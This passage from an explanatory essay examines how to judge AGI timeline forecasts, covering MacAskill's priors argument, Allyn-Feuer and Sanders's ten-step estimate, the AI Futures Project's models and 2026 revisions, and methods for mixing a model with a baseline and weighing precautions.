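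Xu's name gave a ratio twice as large as the one MacAskill asks for, so the size of the number can't be the whole objection. MacAskill answers that some claims are "fishy" as well as unlikely. If he shuffles and deals a pack of cards, any particular order has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet nobody doubts the order they see. A perfect sequence is just as unlikely as any other order from a shuffled pack, but everyone suspects it because it has another plausible explanation, which is that he didn't shuffle the cards.

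People also often believe wrongly that they live at the most important moment in history. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China, who told his ruler that the chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages." Current events are easier to notice than past or future ones, and people who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. Hume's argument about witnesses therefore applies to philosophers too. If this kind of reasoning goes wrong even one time in a hundred, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, however good it seems.

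MacAskill also argues that an educated European in 1600, who believed in werewolves and accepted slavery, could have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Our descendants will probably know more than we do, so they may also be able to use our money better.

He thinks the best argument on the other side is that the economy is growing unusually fast. Even at 2% a year, the economy in 10,000 years would have to produce 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow long before then. If there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around now.

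This raises the prior by a factor of ten thousand. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries, so if every century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is one in ten million. Dividing the 10% evenly among a hundred centuries raises that prior to one in a thousand. A ratio of about 110 is then enough to reach 10%, so most of the increase comes from a fact that nobody disputes. MacAskill accepts that the argument is strong, but it doesn't pick out this century from the others in the next few thousand years.

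MacAskill's argument counts against the claim, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the first superhuman AI will determine the whole future. It has less bearing on AI dates, because AGI could arrive in 2030 without making 2030 the most influential moment in history. Someone judging a forecast should consider the date separately from the claimed consequences, since a low prior for one doesn't imply a low prior for the other.

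MacAskill has since changed his mind about much of this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing forecasters who rely on broad historical patterns with those who study the mechanism behind a particular change. The second group had done better on the spread of the coronavirus, the date of the vaccine, solar power and AI. He wished he had made the comparison more formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters mostly disagree with him. He also had a new reason to think the next decade is unusual: spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

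### When every view is strange

Karnofsky was skeptical for years because the claims seemed too wild. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he considers three positions. His own is that technology developed this century could let people, or their digital descendants, spread through the galaxy. A "conservative" thinks this will happen but take 500 years, or even 100,000. A "skeptic" thinks it will never happen.

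The conservative's date and Karnofsky's are less than a pixel apart on a chart of the galaxy's history. Both put people alive today near the very start of a civilization that could last billions of years. The skeptic avoids that conclusion but has to be sure that no technology, no later generation and no successor species will ever make the journey. Karnofsky gives the skeptic's reasons a combined probability of more than 50% but thinks it would be strange to consider them overwhelmingly likely.

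If every competing view is equally strange, strangeness doesn't change the odds between them. This is a good answer to someone who rejects Karnofsky's view only because it makes the present special. But it doesn't support an early date for AGI, because Karnofsky deliberately treats this century and 100,000 years from now as nearly the same, and a forecaster has to distinguish them. Skeptics about AGI by 2030 also don't need a view on the galaxy's future.

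### Multiplying ten steps

Another way to judge an absurd-sounding claim is to divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting tournaments, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK.

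Each probability in their table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
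| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The definition accounts for much of the low result. To count, AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at $25 an hour or less, and must already be in use on a large scale. A superhuman AI that is too expensive for everyday jobs would not qualify. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that the algorithms are invented at 60%, expect astonishing progress by 2043 and think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100. Quoting their 0.4% against a forecast like Legg's compares two different events, because Legg's concerns what an AI can do rather than how widely people use it.

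Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, and twenty come to 1%. Multiplication can also make AGI look likely. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds it, the chance of going twenty years without it is only 36%. So anyone judging such a forecast has to ask whether the steps are separate and whether each is necessary.

Dependence between steps can change the result enormously. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 3%. Now suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and each step has a 90% chance if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now 30%. This is because success at the first step means AI is probably easy, which raises the second step's chance to 82%.

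Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation, so dependence between the steps doesn't always make AGI more likely. Their case is probably weakest for the first three steps. A better algorithm could learn faster and also cost less to run, so success at the first step may bring much of the progress needed for the next two.

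"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" reaches its estimate of 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. If the estimate for a step overlooks one way of achieving it, that probability is too low. For example, the paper gives faster learning a 40% chance. If that figure covers only one route, and a second, independent route has a 30% chance, the step has a 58% chance. The steps were meant to be general enough to cover any method. But even if this one wasn't, correcting it raises the total only from 0.4% to 0.6%, so an optimist needs to find missed routes at several steps.

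The 16% for cost deserves the closest look because it lowers the total most. It depends on a biological anchor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's later figure and 100,000 times the 10^15 used above for the lifetime anchor. They give an 80% chance that AGI's requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They estimate that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, so $25 an hour bought roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. If either lower figure for the brain is right, the hardware was already cheap enough.

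### What later evidence changes

Some of the ten steps look different in late 2026. METR has measured longer time horizons, which make the first step more likely. Progress on the second has come mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and METR found that AI agents do worse when people judge the work as a whole. This fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's concern that many skills depend on slow feedback from the real world.

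Their hardware forecast has held up well so far. They expected hardware to improve at most 100-fold in fifteen years, or about 1.36 times a year, and Epoch AI has measured annual rates of 1.35 to 1.6 times. Rapid growth in chip sales and data centers makes the fifth step more likely, though supply is still far too small to replace most human workers.

The last five steps can't be settled until 2043, but less time now remains for something to go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave them a combined 38% chance in 2023. If the danger is spread evenly over twenty years, three and a half years without a derailment raise that to about 45%. They expected the danger to grow as AGI came closer, which would make that increase smaller.

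A reader could now raise the probability for the algorithms to 90%, for faster learning to 60% and for affordable running costs to 50%. With 45% for the last five steps together and no change to robots or chip production, the total is about 3%. The event therefore remains unlikely even after a large change of mind about AI, because robots and factories take time to build. A reader who cares only about affordable AI that works at a computer can leave out the robot and chip production steps, which raises the total to 12%.

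### Checks for an absurd-sounding forecast

These five questions help a judge estimate a likelihood ratio without relying on the feeling of absurdity.

1. Would a trend have to break for the forecast to be wrong? In 1988, anyone who denied that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2030 was in effect predicting that prices would stop falling so fast, and needed a reason. But the price trend could continue to 2038 without producing Moravec's human-level robots, so the trend is much weaker evidence for them.

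2. Is there a mechanism? De Forest had one, since radio already carried signals over long distances. More training compute has improved AI systems for years, and researchers partly understand why. Nobody has an equally good account of how a system that completes 16-hour test tasks becomes one that can do a whole job.

3. Do independent lines of evidence agree? The judge should trace each one back to its data. Two forecasts based on the same recent progress, such as Crox's and current expert opinion, are worth little more than one. Evidence from employers about which jobs AI has actually taken over would be more independent of test scores.

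4. Did the same method make earlier predictions that people could check? A success counts only for the part of the method that produced it, so Cotra's good forecast of spending doesn't support her figure for algorithmic progress. A judge can soon check Crox's prediction for the end of 2026.

5. Would the author have said it anyway? A forecast is evidence only if its author would have been less likely to make it in a world where it was false. If a company that needs investors would announce that AGI is near 90% of the time when it is near and 60% of the time when it isn't, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which moves a 2% prior to 3%. MacAskill's change of mind is worth more, because he had argued in print for the other side, though he changed it while many people around him were doing the same. The question applies equally to skeptics. Someone who would have called AGI absurd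 in any year since 1970, whatever the machines of the day could do, provides no evidence by calling it absurd now.

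## Turning an uncertain model into a probability

These checks may leave a judge with a model that seems useful but that nobody should trust completely. The simplest way to use it is to mix its answer with a baseline forecast:

> probability = weight × model's probability + (1 − weight) × baseline

The weight is the probability that the model is roughly sound, and the baseline is the probability the judge would assign if the model were worthless. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. A judge who gives it a weight of 0.4 and has a baseline of 10% gets 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, which is 26%.

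| Weight on the model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 50% |

Each extra 0.1 of weight on the model adds four percentage points to the final probability, so two people who give it weights of 0.3 and 0.5 are only eight points apart. Raising the baseline from 10% to 20% lifts the final probability from 26% to 32%. The baseline also has to be independent of the model. If it comes from experts who have all read the model, the judge counts the model twice.

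To get a median date, the judge should mix the probabilities for each year rather than average the two medians. This invented example again uses a weight of 0.4.

| By | Model | Baseline | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| 2040 | 80% | 25% | 47% |
| 2050 | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 2060 | 95% | 50% | 68% |

The mixture reaches 50% in about 2042. Averaging the medians, 2030 and 2060, with the same weights would give 2048.

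The weight on the model should change as its nearer-term predictions prove right or wrong. If a year's results are twice as likely under a sound model as under a worthless one, a weight of 0.4 rises to 0.57, and the forecast's probability rises from 26% to 33%.

### The AI Futures Model

Forecasters seldom state how much weight they give their model, but some show how far their own forecast departs from it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did this in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025.

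Their milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI. The model starts from METR's trend but allows for three possibilities that a simple extension leaves out: growth in compute and staff may slow, AI may speed up AI research, and each doubling of the time horizon may come faster than the last. The third rests mainly on a theoretical argument. If AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant.

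Nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo chose three years, at an 80% success rate. Lifland's figure was about 130 years, and Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter who called it "complete overkill". The forecast also depends heavily on the faster doublings. Without them, Kokotajlo's date moved from 2029 to 2034, although using the more recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

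With Lifland's settings, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model, forecasting 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and was glad he had. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085.

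Kokotajlo moved the model's date back one year, to 2030, although his intuition favored an earlier date. After the progress of the past five years, he found it hard to believe that the automated coder was more than five years off. He decided that this intuition was probably wrong and that he should err on the side of caution. He also widened his range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

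### Repairs moved the date more than evidence did

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Most of the change came from repairing the model. For the five-year version of the comparison, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives this breakdown:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Early AI systems speed up AI research less | About 2 years |
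| Compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labor | About 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of a year came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The largest item included a bug and an oversight. The old model had assumed that software improvements never get harder to find.

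Critics had already found other faults in the old model. In one version, the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to a finite total:

> 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at fifteen minutes or a billionth of a second. The forecasters gave no range for the 10%, even though it largely determined the date. A physicist who reviewed the code fitted two curves to METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters corrected several errors and paid the physicist $500. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged others to build a better model.

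That challenge doesn't answer the objection, since the best available model can still deserve a low weight. The repaired model gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date. Someone who had trusted the old model completely would have said 50%, while someone who had given it a weight of 0.4 and a 10% baseline the remaining 0.6 would have said 26%. The repaired model may be wrong too, but a revision that large shows the risk of treating a model's output as a finished probability.

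### The revisions of 2026

Within months, new evidence moved the dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The starting dates are slightly earlier than those they gave in December.) They had added METR's new test results and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

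Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The change is a judgment about what the measurements mean, so a reader who was less impressed could accept the same data and keep the later date.

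The AI Futures Project's next update, later in 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed the method. The forecasters stopped relying on time horizons alone because they couldn't tell how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and mixed the results.

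They gave uplift the most weight. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

> months left = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and needed to reach 20, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. That would take 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, from the summer of 2026 to the spring of 2028. But the current uplift is disputed. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4 in an April survey, which would leave 13 months. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and the lower figure would leave about 44 months. The employees probably overestimated, while METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

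All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It's a weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and ran them through the same larger model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledged that they might have favored their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift figures.

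Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the combined model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. He didn't use a formula, but the result is the same as giving the model a weight of 0.8 and giving a weight of 0.2 to a baseline of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Anyone who thinks the baseline or the model's weight is too high can substitute other numbers.

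These forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier versions were unclear about this, and the forecasters had not all assumed the same thing. To get an ordinary probability, a reader has to average again, this time over whether a slowdown happens. If there is a one-in-four chance of a serious slowdown, and the automated coder would have a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if that happened, Halstead's 60% becomes 50%.

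### Uncertainty is not safety

Some people respond to forecasts like these by pointing out that the model could be wrong, then acting as if nothing unusual will happen. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". The mixing formula shows that distrusting a model moves the answer toward the baseline, not toward zero. A judge who trusts the 50% model at only 0.2 can't consistently go below 10%, even with a baseline of zero. To say 1%, the judge would have to trust the model at 0.02 or less, which is a very confident judgment about a subject the judge considers too uncertain to forecast.

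A model's errors can also make its forecast either too early or too late. Cotra's model underestimated algorithmic progress, which made her date too late, so people who found its flaws reassuring were mistaken.

The opposite mistake is to act on any claim with high enough stakes, however weak the evidence. During the argument over the AI 2027 model, one reader asked whether its rigor mattered, since the human species was at stake and any alarm that spread was welcome. But anyone can easily raise the stakes of a claim. If a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion lives justifies some expense, so does a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagines someone being pressed for the exact probability that the next president will be a potato. Whatever number they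 give, multiplying it by an enormous stake doesn't make it any better supported.

### Probability and precaution

It helps to settle the probability first and only then ask what to do about it. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if:

> probability > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose early AGI would cause a loss of 20 units that a precaution costing 1 unit would prevent. The precaution is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so everyone in the first table should take it, whatever weight they give the model. If the precaution costs 5 units, the threshold is 25%, and the decision depends on the weight. A judge who gives the model a weight of 0.4 would take the precaution, but one who gives it a weight of 0.3 would not. Someone who thinks a 10% chance is enough to justify preparing should say 10% and doesn't need to inflate it to 50%.

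In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They would plan for dangerous abilities around the earlier plausible dates, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building a testing program too soon. Governments can wait for signs of displacement before helping displaced workers, but they need years to set up the programs, so that work has to begin earlier.

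Precautions have drawbacks too. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones and discourage an unknowable amount of research. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from lopsided losses, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of spending. A real decision has to include the chance that a precaution fails or does harm, which the formula above leaves out.

### If you expect to change your mind

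Many people say they will take early dates seriously once they see more impressive systems. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith argues that if they already expect to see such systems, they should take the dates more seriously now. He was writing about the risk of catastrophe from AI, but the rule applies to any probability:

> probability today = average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is

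Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 26% chance, and gives AI a 40% chance of completing month-long software projects by the end of 2027. The reader would raise the AGI estimate to 50% if AI reaches that milestone and lower it to 15% if it doesn't. Together, these numbers imply a 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 29% chance of AGI by 2035. The reader should therefore raise the 26% estimate to 29% or revise one of the other three numbers.

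The rule allows a probability to be more likely to rise than to fall. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can expect the newspaper to raise that to 100%. A 1% chance of falling to zero balances the likely small rise. But under the rule, the chance that a probability will ever grow *x* times larger is at most 1 in *x*. A skeptic who gives AGI by 2035 a 1% chance must therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. If they suspect that one more impressive release would raise it that far, 1% is too low.

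Carlsmith caught himself making this mistake. He had published a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070, along with a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together these implied that if he faced such systems, he would be about 92% sure things would turn out fine. He realized he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

The rule applies only to later opinions that the person expects to be better informed. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane takes off, but that is no reason to raise the estimate on the ground. The rule also doesn't require anyone to defend an old number, and Carlsmith recommends just saying "oops" if the evidence really is a surprise.

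Kokotajlo's December forecast may have broken the rule. He wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and that he expected his next revision to move that way. If he expected the *average* revision to raise his probability for any given year, he should have raised it in December. He may instead have thought that a small move toward earlier dates was likely and a large move toward later dates was unlikely but possible, which the rule allows.

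Median dates are harder to judge this way, because the rule concerns probabilities. Someone who gives AGI a steady 5% chance each year has a median date about 14 years away, and every year without AGI moves that date one year later. That person would look like the forecasters in the joke about AI always being twenty years off, but their forecasts would be consistent.

More evidence won't necessarily narrow the range of dates either. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If progress is slower than expected, the probability spreads over the many later years in which compute and staff are growing more slowly.

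### The range of forecasts in 2026

The headline dates for advanced AI range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, but they refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave the mid-century dates.

| Forecast | Event | Central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear about slowdowns |
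| Metaculus and the betting site Manifold, combined, late 2025 | AGI, by several definitions | 2030 | None given |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Unclear about slowdowns |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

The survey's date is not very firm. The median is 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and it depends on how the question is worded. Researchers answer differently when asked how likely an event is by a given year than when asked in which year it will reach a given probability. Sarma and colleagues say that such differences in wording can shift the date by ten to fifteen years for the same event.

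Different definitions explain only part of the gap. An automated coder could arrive well before AGI, but in December Lifland expected only about two years between the automated coder and an AI far better than people at virtually everything. Adding that to mid-2030 gives about 2032, still fifteen years before the survey's date, although the survey's question also covers physical tasks. The forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve, especially about whether automating coding will lead to much faster progress in everything else.

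### What should move the estimate

A reader can prepare for new evidence by writing down now which results would change the estimate and by how much. Several would point to earlier dates:

- Time horizons keep doubling every four months or so, on tests with enough long tasks to measure them.
- Careful studies, rather than staff surveys, find that coding uplift is large and growing quickly.
- AI revenue grows at least fourfold in 2026, a threshold Kokotajlo set in advance.
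- AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or automates more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues say either should prompt planners to revise any scenario that assumes a long wait.

Revenue growth of twofold or less would be a reason to expect a longer wait. So would slower growth in time horizons once reinforcement learning takes up most training compute, which Kokotajlo thought more likely than not within a year or two of his December forecast. Other reasons would be smaller gains from larger training runs, and test scores that keep rising while employers still can't hand over whole jobs to AI.

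How far each result should move the estimate depends on what the reader expected, so a system that performs about as well as predicted should change it very little, however startling the system is to use. Carlsmith had predicted rapid improvement in language models but was still shaken when he tried the new ones in 2023. He concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected what he already knew.
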